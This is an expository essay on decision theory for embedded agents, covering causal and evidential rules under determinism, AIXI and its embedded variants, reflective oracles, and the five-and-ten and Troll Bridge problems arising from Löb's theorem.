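Suppose the robot has no idea about 1900 and gives $H$ a probability of 0.5. If it holds this probability fixed while supposing that its arm goes up, $D$ can be true only where $H$ is true, so its confidence in $D$ drops from 0.9 to 0.5 or less. The same happens when it supposes that its arm stays down. If it instead holds $D$ fixed at 0.9, $H$ has a probability of at least 0.9 supposing the arm goes up and at most 0.1 supposing it stays down, so the robot will raise its arm to get the good news about 1900. In the 2014 blog post *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the problem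 to the causal theorist's advice to hold fixed whatever we can't influence. That includes the distant past and the laws, which leave only one act open if determinism is true.

Elga lists several possible responses but is not happy with any of them. A causal decision theorist could say that our choices influence which laws hold, or that the past would have been different if we had acted otherwise. Some have proposed holding the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other, but nobody has a general account of when to do which. A problem that combined the two bets would be especially awkward.

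In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Kment (2023) proposes that an agent evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts the agent's decision doesn't affect. Suzie would then evaluate Bet 1 on the assumption that yesterday's state left her free to take it, and the $10 would no longer enter the calculation.

### Acts that contradict the state

In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021), Toby Solomon describes a problem that doesn't depend on unusual bets. Calculating expected utility requires pairing each act with each state. If some states settle what the agent will do, some pairs are contradictory and have no sensible utility. Pruss had already noticed in *Causal decision theory and determinism* (2010) that, under determinism, one of the two utilities the agent is trying to compare doesn't exist.

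The robot has this problem on an ordinary morning if it is sure that its program determines which road it takes. These are the figures for evaluating the short road:

| State | Probability | Worth of going short |
|---|---|---|
| Program determines "short", road flooded | 0.24 | 0 |
| Program determines "short", road dry | 0.16 | 10 |
| Program determines "long", road flooded | 0.06 | undefined |
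| Program determines "long", road dry | 0.54 | undefined |

Evidential decision theory never uses the last two rows, because conditioning on "short" removes them. Since the robot can't influence what its program determines, the causal rule gives every state its full probability whichever act it is evaluating, and so has to multiply 0.54 by a number that doesn't exist.

Solomon sees three possible repairs, each with a drawback. The robot could reason as though nothing had determined its choice yet, despite its evidence that something has. It could give the contradictory pairs a probability of zero. The simplest way is to scale up the probabilities of the other rows, but this gives the evidential answer, 1.6 / 0.4 = 4, and removes the argument for always taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Or it could fill the gaps with 0 and 10, the values the short road would have if the robot could take it in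 those states. This restores the 7, but the same reasoning has Suzie bet on a $10 prize she knows she can't win.

Solomon thinks Pearl's approach is best understood as the first repair and Lewis's as the last. On this interpretation, a leading form of causal decision theory includes a version of reading (c). Someone who makes the first repair still models programs as causing choices, but while deliberating they set aside the possibility that anything has settled the present choice. Solomon presents this as a challenge to causal decision theorists and does not claim to have refuted them. They can't dismiss it by doubting determinism in general, because the challenge concerns whether *this* choice might be predetermined, and a rational agent can believe that it might.

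### The laws as a predictor

Fusco defends causal decision theory by treating the laws of nature as another predictor. If $D$ is true, $H$ amounts to a forecast, made in 1900, that you will raise your hand. You can be very confident that the forecast is right without having any idea what it is. As you become more confident that you will raise your hand, you also become more confident that the forecast was "raise". This can change your estimate of what each act is worth, just as the robot's estimate changed when its credence in going short changed. Philosophers call this *decision dependence*.

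In Fusco's main example, someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday a very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected them to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected them to go. Out of habit, they start 75 percent confident that they will stay and that she has predicted it. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. Staying looks better, so they become more confident of staying, which makes it look better still.

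The same person, with the same initial confidence, now faces a different problem. A second predictor has put $20 in their bank account if she expected them to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is better by $5 whatever she predicted, so they get on the bus and end up confident that she predicted they would go.

This person starts both problems with the same probabilities and chooses differently, but the probabilities are no longer the same by the time they act. Fusco argues that Elga's proof therefore doesn't establish what it was meant to. The proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both of the answers Elga wants, but an agent who starts with one set may end up with a different set in each problem, depending on the prizes on offer.

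If an agent faces both New Jersey problems at once, the prizes add up. Staying is worth $30 if the forecasts were "stay" and nothing if they were "go", while going is worth $25 or $20. Neither act is better in both cases, so this is no longer a Newcomb problem and the argument for two-boxing doesn't apply.

The reply works well for New Jersey, but it is harder to apply to the bet on the laws. Someone who takes the bus after a forecast of "stay" has only proved the predictor wrong, but if the forecast follows from the laws, proving it wrong means that those are not the laws. Suppose the robot has become certain that it will raise its arm, and still gives $D$ a probability of 0.9. Then $H$ also has a probability of at least 0.9. The robot asks how it would do by keeping its arm down. If it holds $H$ fixed, because it can't influence 1900, then $D$ is false with a probability of at least 0.9,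 and betting against $D$ looks at least as good as betting on it. The chain of inequalities above gives the same result for *any* probabilities, as long as the robot holds $H$ fixed, so the robot can't avoid this result by changing its confidence in its own act.

To get the obvious answer, the robot must let the facts about 1900 vary when it considers the alternative. Fusco doesn't want to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and argues that the New Jersey choices can be made without settling this. That seems right for those choices, because the prizes depend only on the forecast and the destination. But in the bet on the laws, the prize depends on which of the two would have been different.

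Joyce had replied to Ahmed in 2016 that an agent in such a case faces no real decision if $D$ is true, because one of its options is then impossible. In Fusco's account of this reply, the agent should consider only what happens if $D$ is false, however confident it is in $D$. This protects the usual argument for two-boxing in the bet on the past. But in the bet on the laws, it implies that the robot should bet against a theory it is 90 percent sure of.

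Fusco has some sympathy with Joyce, and adds that an agent who believes one of its options is impossible can still choose *which* one to believe is impossible, by making up its mind. This agent is still subject to the laws and to prediction. It only needs to be free to change its credences about its own acts as it deliberates, which is a much smaller exemption than reading (c) describes.

### What has to give way

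Ahmed's cases show that ignoring an act's causes when comparing acts can leave an agent worse off. If the robot's program only makes a choice likely, the robot can suppose it chooses otherwise and keep its beliefs about the program. But if the program settles the choice, supposing otherwise contradicts something the robot believes, so it has to decide which belief to give up.

Suppose a robot with a cautious program asks what would happen if it took the short road. It might imagine that its program had been bold. The manager would then have read a bold program, the probability of a flood would be 0.6, and the short road would be worth 4. Cutting the arrow into the act amounts to imagining instead that the program was as the manager found it, but a hardware fault sent the robot down the short road. The forecast would then stay the same, and a robot that doesn't know which program it has would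 value the short road at 7.

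## 2005 to 2025: the boundary in the theory of universal learning agents

In the philosophers' examples, the robot already has its probabilities at the start. Researchers in artificial intelligence also want to know how an agent could learn them. AIXI is the best-known theoretical answer, and Demski and Garrabrant use it as their model of a dualistic agent. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and developed the theory in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

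### AIXI term by term

AIXI interacts with an environment for $m$ steps. At each step it sends an action $a$ and gets back an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big(r_k + \dots + r_m\big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment. Given a sequence of actions as input, $q$ prints a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum covers all the programs that would print a particular sequence. That sequence includes everything AIXI has already seen, so AIXI learns by excluding from the sum any program that would have printed something different.

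Each remaining program has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 20-bit program counts four times as much as a 22-bit one. AIXI gives more weight to simple explanations but still gives some to any complicated one that fits. Researchers call this weighting the *Solomonoff prior*, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed the method of prediction behind it.

The rest of the formula adds up the rewards still to come, alternating between maximum and sum. Each maximum stands for a choice by AIXI, and each sum averages over what the environment might do next. The order matters because AIXI will see each observation before it chooses its next action. Suppose there is no manager, the robot gives a flood a probability of 0.3, and it can climb to a lookout before it picks a road, which lowers its reward by 1. If it sees a dry road, it will take the short one and get 10,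 and if it sees water, it will take the long one and get 6. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 7.8 if it climbs and 7 if it chooses without looking, so it climbs. AIXI explores for the same reason, whenever the information adds more to its expected reward than getting it takes away.

### An agent outside its own hypotheses

AIXI fits reading (b), on which outcomes are a given function of the agent's act. AIXI doesn't know which program it faces, but every program is a function from actions to observations and rewards. This is close to Savage's framework, with programs as the states and plans of action as the acts. The weights of the programs don't depend on what AIXI does, and AIXI assigns no probabilities to its actions, which are inputs to the programs.

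A function from actions to rewards also can't distinguish influence from prediction. Suppose a robot built on these lines meets the road manager every morning and finds the short road flooded on six out of every ten days it goes that way. Programs that release water when they receive the input "short" fit this record well. The robot will eventually take the long road, as the evidential rule recommends, but it will treat its choice as a cause of the flood.

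AIXI also fits reading (d), on which the agent is larger than its world and knows all logical truths. It has to know what every program would print, including programs that run forever without printing anything more. No computer can work this out in general, so AIXI is uncomputable, although every environment it considers is computable. In Demski and Garrabrant's words, the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environment, so none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world with an AIXI in it.

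An embedded agent is too small to hold a complete model of a world that contains it, so the true description of the world isn't among the hypotheses it can store.

The usual guarantees for learning agents assume that the agent's prior gives some probability to the true environment. Demski and Garrabrant call this assumption *realizability*, and game theorists say that the agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*. AIXI predicts fairly well even without it, since in any environment its total error exceeds that of any given program by at most an amount that depends on the program's weight in the prior. But Demski and Garrabrant know of only two optimality results for AIXI's *actions*, and both assume realizability. The first, which they consider almost true by definition, holds if the environment is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior. The second applies to a version of AIXI that randomises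 its actions, in environments that some program with access to coin flips could produce.

More memory wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, however large the sheet of paper, because the route depends partly on the map.

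Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring tried to put the agent inside the world in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring measure an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer. The designer, rather than the agent, then looks at reality from outside, and selects an agent to place in it.

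### Planning with beliefs about one's own acts

In 2015 Everitt and colleagues left aside the question of where beliefs come from. They asked how an agent should plan over many steps if its beliefs cover its own acts. In their *physicalistic* model, the world has a hidden state $s$ with information about the agent that the agent itself can't see. If $h_i$ is the history of acts and percepts before step $i$, the agent's beliefs have the form

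$$\mu(s, a_1e_1\dots a_te_t) = \mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\mu(a_i \mid s, h_i)\;\mu(e_i \mid s, h_i, a_i)$$

This extends their one-step model, with a factor for the agent's own act at every step. Everitt and colleagues count evidential and causal decision theory as non-dualistic, and so concede half of the philosophers' reply, namely that these theories do include the agent's acts in the model. Their account of Savage also omits his states, which he would have used to describe a correlation, though it keeps a probability distribution over results for each act.

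The model must give every act a positive probability in every hidden state, because the agent can't condition on an act with zero probability. But the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so its beliefs about itself are never quite right. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch because they are studying problems of planning rather than inaccurate beliefs.

The evidential rule extends to decisions with many steps in two ways, depending on how much of its own future the agent treats as evidence, while the causal rule extends in only one way.

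| Rule | Evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | The history so far and the next act |
| Policy-evidential | The history so far and the agent's whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise |
| Causal | The history so far |

Even a causal agent learns from its past acts. A causal robot that took the short road yesterday can infer something about its program from that choice, but it ignores what today's choice would indicate about the program. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent makes the same predictions whether it intervenes on its next act alone or on its whole plan, because future interventions give no evidence about anything earlier.

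They separate the two evidential rules with a story about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent carries the parasite with probability 0.5. The illness lowers the agent's utility by 10. A doctor will cure it, but the visit lowers utility by 4. An agent that avoids the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if healthy, but will meet one with probability 0.2 if infected. Petting the kitten raises utility by 1. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, so both evidential agents would refuse to pet it, because petting would be evidence of infection.

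The action-evidential agent reasons one act at a time. If it avoids the doctor, there is a 0.4 chance that no kitten will appear, which would mean that it was ill. There is a 0.6 chance that a kitten will appear, and refusing to pet it would leave a 1 in 21 probability of infection. The expected cost of avoiding the doctor is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10/21, or about 4.3, so the agent pays the doctor 4. The policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan, "avoid the doctor and don't pet any kitten", as evidence. Given that plan, the probability of infection is 11/31 and the expected cost is about 3.5, so this agent avoids the doctor, partly because of how it would treat a kitten it may never meet.

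The result depends on how the model treats an agent that meets no kitten. Such an agent still makes a second choice, which has no consequences, and its beliefs assign a probability of one half to the option in its plan. If that probability were one, the same calculation would give a probability of infection of about 0.51, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor too. So when a whole plan counts as evidence, even the probability of an act with no consequences can change the decision.

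The causal rule also behaves oddly when a problem has several steps. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent knows it would otherwise take both boxes, so it signs, takes one box and expects $700,000. Both evidential agents refuse the contract, take one box anyway and expect $990,000. But they would decline a free look into the opaque box before choosing, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing what was inside.

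Everitt and colleagues judge a rule by how much utility it earns, a standard that two-boxers reject. The causal rule does badly by this standard in the Newcomb problems, and the evidential rules do badly in the parasite problems. Everitt and colleagues therefore accept neither as the final answer. They also deny that either theory is fully physicalistic. If an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with the same source code, the two choices must match as a matter of logic, and no arrow in a causal graph represents that link.

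Everitt and colleagues also show that folding the hidden state into the randomness of the environment can change what the causal agent does, even if the probability of each percept given each act stays the same. The evidential agents behave as before. For the robot, if we count last night's sluice setting as a hidden state, the causal rule uses the flood probability of 0.3 and values the short road at 7. If we leave the sluice out and say only that a robot on the short road meets a flood with probability 0.6, the causal rule has no hidden state to hold fixed and values the short road at 4. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. Savage's framework had the same gap, and it remains even with the agent's acts included in the model.

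### When AIXI predicts its own actions

The most obvious way to embed AIXI is to let each program generate the whole history, including the actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. It learns from its own actions as well as its percepts, because when it considers an action, the programs that gave that action a high probability gain weight. Joint AIXI is therefore a kind of action-evidential agent. Researchers had usually assumed that it fails, but nobody had proved it.

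Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment, in which the reward equals the agent's action, either 0 or 1. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero. The probability ordinary AIXI assigns to them stays above a fixed positive level, whatever the actions. So an agent that tries to explain its own behaviour can fail to learn that its reward equals its action.

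In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, and no program could compute the harmful sequence. Joint AIXI picks its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is uncomputable, so the process that picks its actions is not among its hypotheses.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial repair. Some programs stop printing partway through, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually predicts every percept correctly in any deterministic computable environment that keeps running, even if an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They have proved something much narrower than the usual claim that AIXI breaks down when it becomes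 part of the world.

### An agent among its own hypotheses

If the problem is that the agent is more powerful than its hypotheses, one remedy is to give both the same powers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this in 2015 with a *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a machine is to output 1, even if that machine can consult the same oracle.

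This seems to raise the problem of the map and the builders, because a machine could ask whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the problem by answering at random in borderline cases. Here it says yes or no with equal probability, so the machine's chance of outputting 1 is exactly one half and neither answer is wrong. The 2015 work proved that such oracles exist, and a version of AIXI that uses one can have hypotheses about worlds that contain other agents like itself.

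That agent still kept its policy apart from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues removed this separation in November 2025. Their agent has beliefs about *universes*. A universe $\lambda$ is a single process that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent averages over universes, weighting each by its probability $w(\lambda)$, to get a prediction $\rho$ with two parts. The *self-model* $\rho(a \mid h)$ is an act credence, the probability that the agent will do $a$ after history $h$. The environment model $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ is the probability of percept $e$ if the agent does $a$ after $h$.

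The *embedded Bayes-optimal agent* repeats three steps. It picks the plan with the highest expected reward according to its environment model, observes the result, and updates its beliefs about universes on both its action and its percept. When it considers an action, universes in which it would probably take that action gain weight:

$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

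An action can therefore change what the agent expects in two ways. It may have effects within each universe, and it is also evidence about which universe the agent is in.

The robot example shows the difference this makes. The robot's program is either bold (it always chooses short) or cautious (it always chooses long). In both columns below, the program is bold with probability 0.4 and a flood has probability 0.3. The program and the flood are dependent in the first column and independent in the second.

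| Universe | Coupled beliefs | Decoupled beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bold program, short road flooded | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Bold program, short road dry | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Cautious program, short road flooded | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Cautious program, short road dry | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| **Probability of flood given "I go short"** | **0.6** | **0.3** |
| **Value of the short road** | **4** | **7** |

When the agent considers the short road, it removes the cautious universes in both columns, but this changes the probability of a flood only if its beliefs are coupled. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an agent acts exactly as a dualistic agent would if its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment. The proof assumes that no universe rules out any history. So an agent's beliefs about its own actions change its behavior only if they also carry information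 about the rest of the world.

They measure the coupling by the *mutual information* between policy and environment, which is how much learning about one would tell the agent about the other. It is about 0.21 bits in the coupled column and zero in the decoupled column. They also prove that the Solomonoff prior couples the two for any choice of universal computer, as long as there are at least two possible actions and two possible percepts. This is because a program for a universe can reuse its parts. If the manager predicts the robot by running a copy of its program, a description of the universe needs to contain that program only once. Such a universe has a shorter description than one with an equally complicated but unrelated manager, so it gets more weight. An agent that prefers simple explanations therefore can't start out treating itself and its world as independent.

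### What the guarantees assume

The central theorem about learning has a grain-of-truth condition. If the agent gives enough weight to the universe it is in, its predictions come to match that universe with probability 1. The agent's beliefs must also give every action a nonzero probability after every history, or the plan it is looking for would be undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this second condition a *grain of uncertainty*.

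The grain of truth is harder to secure here than for an ordinary learner, because the real universe includes the agent. Changing the agent's initial beliefs may change what it does, and therefore which universe its hypotheses must include. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle solves this problem. An embedded agent with access to one can run on the same kind of machine as its hypotheses, so such agents can consider a universe containing one or more of them as a hypothesis, provided that a machine with the oracle could also produce the rest of the environment.

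They prove a similar result for their own oracle, which answers questions only about the predictions of $\rho$. Their proof that this oracle exists limits how often a machine may consult it, so the agent must approximate by looking only a limited number of steps ahead. All agents that use the oracle must also start with the same beliefs.

Looking ahead a *fixed* number of steps and trusting the self-model for the rest takes less computation, but it can fail. For any such number, Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a choice of universal computer for which the agent never settles on the best plan, even though it has a grain of truth. Agents that look further and further ahead, with smaller and smaller errors, avoid this.

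Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices either. The learning theorem covers only the actual history, so a false belief about an action the agent never takes may survive forever. The robot might believe that only robots in terrible worlds leave the long road. Taking the short road would then be evidence that its own world is terrible, so it never does and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some initial beliefs make that policy look best to the agent. They note that evidential reasoning may make this problem worse, because departing from habit can itself count as evidence of a bad world.

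None of these theorems shows that an embedded agent has to reason evidentially. A robot that reasons causally could accept every probability in the coupled column and still value the short road at 7. Meulemans and colleagues argue that intervention is the right model only for an agent that is separate from its world, but they chose the evidential rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

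The boundary in reading (b) also returns when the agent makes its choice. To find the best plan, the embedded agent must first extract from $\rho$ a function from actions to percepts, and then maximise over it as AIXI does. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a dualistic agent certain of this one environment would behave identically. They think the two agents still differ in what they believe, and that this matters for an agent that uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore. That seems right, but because the two can behave identically, observers couldn't always tell from an agent's choices whether it regards itself as part of the world.

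### Choice and belief

The work on oracles shows that "the agent is larger than its world" can mean two things. It may mean that the agent is too powerful to appear in its own hypotheses, and a reflective oracle solves this problem. It may also mean that a real agent has too little memory and time to consider complete descriptions of its world, and an oracle does not solve this problem. An agent with a reflective oracle can be part of its world and still have unlimited computing power. It models how an ideal agent could exist alongside equally powerful agents, but we can't use it to judge whether a robot with a small processor is well designed.

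Neither problem comes from how decision theory evaluates acts. The evidential and causal rules need probabilities only for the things that matter to the choice, and they work as well with the robot's four-row table as with every possible program. Savage applied his theory to small worlds for this reason. The part of (d) about size is therefore an objection to an account of belief, on which an agent starts with every complete hypothesis about its world and learns by ruling some out. It applies equally to statisticians who learn this way and never choose anything.

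Nobody can run AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant say they are happy to study such idealisations, as theoretical computer scientists do. They object that AIXI succeeds by having the true world among its hypotheses, so it can't teach us much about agents whose hypotheses don't include it. This is a good reason to want another theory of learning, but it doesn't change the rules for choosing.

It is harder for decision theorists to leave the part of (d) about logic to others. Neither Savage's framework nor Jeffrey's allows an agent to be uncertain about a logical truth, and, as we saw, an agent that is certain what its own program will output cannot condition on the alternatives. Everitt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring every act to have a positive probability, and Meulemans and colleagues avoid it by making the agent unsure which program it is running. Neither solution would be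 available to an agent that had read its own program and could work out the output.

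## 2017 to 2019: the charge is made in full, and philosophers answer

An agent that had read its own program and worked out the output would be certain what it was about to do. Demski and Garrabrant base the decision-theory part of their charge on this possibility. Emmy, unlike Alexei, isn't given a function from acts to outcomes, and her own act is one more fact about her world. If she reasons about herself as she reasons about everything else, she may learn in advance what she will do. She then has to ask what would happen if she did something she knows she won't do.

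Demski and Garrabrant think the case exposes a gap in our understanding of choice, because it is confusing even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger pile of money. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will get stuck on this case.

Their example is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the ten. But suppose it is certain that it will take the five. Conditioning on "I take the ten" then gives 0/0, so the agent values taking the five at 5 but can't assign a value to taking the ten.

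### Two programs and a theorem

The problem is worse for an agent that chooses by proving theorems about itself. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a technical note from December 2013, Fallenstein traces the problem to a design by Vladimir Slepnev. For each act $a$, Slepnev's agent tries to prove a sentence of the form "$a \rightarrow U = n$", where $U$ is the agent's utility, then takes the act with the highest $n$. The arrow is the *material conditional*. "$A \rightarrow B$" means only that $A$ is false or $B$ is true, so it is true whenever $A$ is false. If the agent takes the five, then "I take the ten → I get \$1" is true, and so is "I take the ten → I get a million dollars".

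Demski and Garrabrant use a simplified version with two programs, one for the world and one for the agent:

```
Universe U:
    if A returns 10, return 10
    if A returns 5, return 5

Agent A:
    spend some time looking for proofs of
        "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)",  with x, y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

A standard technique called quining lets each program refer to its own code and the other's. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it takes the five, even though one would expect it to find no proof that the five is better and so to take the ten.

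The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ has a proof" in some formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it can prove $P$:

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

A system is reliable if $\Box P \rightarrow P$ is true for every sentence $P$. But by Löb's theorem, a reliable system can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only when it can also prove $P$.

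The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if $L$ has a proof, then $P$". Assume the system can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Now suppose that $L$ has a proof. Then the system can prove the equivalent statement "if $L$ has a proof, then $P$". It can also prove that $L$ has a proof, by checking the proof. Together these give it a proof of $P$, and by the assumption $P$ is true. So if $L$ has a proof, then $P$. This is equivalent to $L$, so we have proved $L$. Since $L$ has a proof, $P$ is true.

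For the agent, let $P$ be "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and returns 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
3. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
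4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove $P$. It does so and takes the five.

The agent's logic is valid. It takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would bring it nothing, and that statement is true only because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thought won't correct the error, since the agent found the proof by thinking for a long time.

"Long enough" doesn't have to mean forever, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and speed. Self-fulfilling proofs can even be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Because of Löb's theorem, two copies of FairBot always cooperate with each other, even though joint defection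 looks just as consistent.

A reader of *Decision Theory*, the 2018 post with a shorter version of this argument, asked why the agent doesn't prove the opposite and take the ten. Demski answered that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code, which first checks for a reason to take the five. An agent that accepted a proof favoring either bill, and tried short proofs first, would take the ten here, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If we rewrite the universe so that it does the same thing but is harder to predict, the proof that each bill is worth its face value gets longer, while the spurious proof hardly changes.

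Fallenstein traces the problem to comparing acts. An agent that takes any act it can prove will bring at least \$7 is safe. It takes the act its theorem is about, so the theorem can't be true merely because its condition is false. But an agent that wants the *best* act also has to prove something about the acts it won't take, and it can prove anything about those.

### Does Löb's theorem affect Jeffrey's agent?

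The five-and-ten proof doesn't affect an agent that uses Jeffrey's formula, because conditional probability isn't the probability of a material conditional. The robot has a probability of 0.6 of taking the long road and 0.16 of taking the short road and finding it dry. The material conditional "I take the short road → the road is dry" is true in both cases, so its probability is 0.76. The probability that the road is dry *given* that the robot takes the short road is 0.4. If the robot becomes more confident that it will take the long road, the probability of the material conditional rises towards 1, but the conditional probability can stay at 0.4.

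So step 2 of the proof has no counterpart for Jeffrey's agent. Taking the five makes "I take the ten → I get nothing" true, but it leaves the agent's probability of getting nothing, given that it takes the ten, at 0/0 rather than 1. Being certain of its own act is a problem for Jeffrey's agent, but this use of Löb's theorem applies only to agents that act on proofs of material conditionals.

Another use of the theorem does reveal a problem for some agents that rely on conditional expectations. These expectations are undefined (0/0) for any act the agent is certain it won't take. An obvious repair is the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent take any such act at once. Unless its logic is inconsistent, an agent with this rule can't be certain of its act in advance, so it can always condition. *Troll Bridge*, a post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, shows how such an agent can still go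 wrong.

The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge under it. It can also wade through a stream, for 0. It gives probability 0 to anything that logic refutes. Under the "chicken rule", it crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and doesn't cross if its probability of not crossing is 0. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and wades if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

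Let $C$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose that $C$ has a proof. The agent is then certain of $C$. If its probability of crossing is above 0, crossing has an expected utility of −10, so it wades. It can therefore cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So a proof of $C$ would make $C$ true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $C$. It ends up certain that it would get −10 by crossing, and it would still refuse to cross if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

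One reader thought this reasoning was sane, since an agent that crosses really would have something wrong with it. The reply in the comments compares the agent to a chess player, who has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane, without assuming that only an insane player would make it. That seems right to me as a rule for evaluating moves, but the troll is an unusual opponent, and *Troll Bridge* allows that the problem may be too hard.

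Jeffrey's theory supplies only one part of this argument, probabilities that respect logic. The chicken rule and the troll are additions. The result still matters to anyone who wants to build an agent on Jeffrey's formula, because it shows that a natural way to avoid 0/0 creates problems of its own. It doesn't apply to programs that learn only by trial and error and never reason about proofs.

The theorem also creates problems for theories that treat belief as all or nothing. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences like $L$. Many models in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on these logics.

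### Acts with probability zero

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers at the same institute as Demski and Garrabrant, use the 0/0 problem against evidential decision theory. They imagine an evidential agent, Eve, who can take \$1 or \$100 and is certain that she will take the \$1. Their version of the evidential rule leaves out any act with probability 0, so Eve takes the \$1. In their words, evidential agents "condition, they don't counterfact". They credit Spohn with observing that an evidential agent with extreme enough beliefs about itself can end up doing anything.

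Schwarz rejects this argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post based on a referee report. He takes it to rest on two assumptions. One is that an act with probability 0 has an undefined value, which many philosophers deny. The other is that any number is greater than "undefined", which he doesn't think anyone should find plausible.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't quite make the second assumption, since they drop the \$100 from the comparison instead of ranking it last. But dropping it is also an extra rule that Jeffrey's formula doesn't require. If the formula gives the \$100 no value, Eve gets no advice, which is different from being advised to take the \$1. She still has to do something, though, so Schwarz's other point matters more.

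That point depends on what conditional probability is. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the familiar ratio formula is a theory of conditional probability rather than its definition, and so could be wrong. People had the idea of one thing being likely given another long before they had the formula. The ratio is also undefined when the condition has probability 0, even where the answer is clear. For example, if a number is chosen at random between 0 and 1, the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is 0, but given that it is 0.5, it is certainly less than 0.6.

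Hájek proposes to treat conditional probability as *primitive*, which means that we start with it and derive ordinary probabilities from it. The ratio then becomes a constraint, which we can write as

$$P(A \,\&\, B) = P(A) \times P(B, \text{ given } A)$$

When $P(A)$ is positive, this fixes the conditional probability. When $P(A)$ is 0, both sides are 0, so the equation holds whatever conditional probability the agent assigns. An agent that is certain it will take the five can therefore be certain that it would get \$10 if it took the ten. It values the ten at 10 and the five at 5, so it takes the ten.

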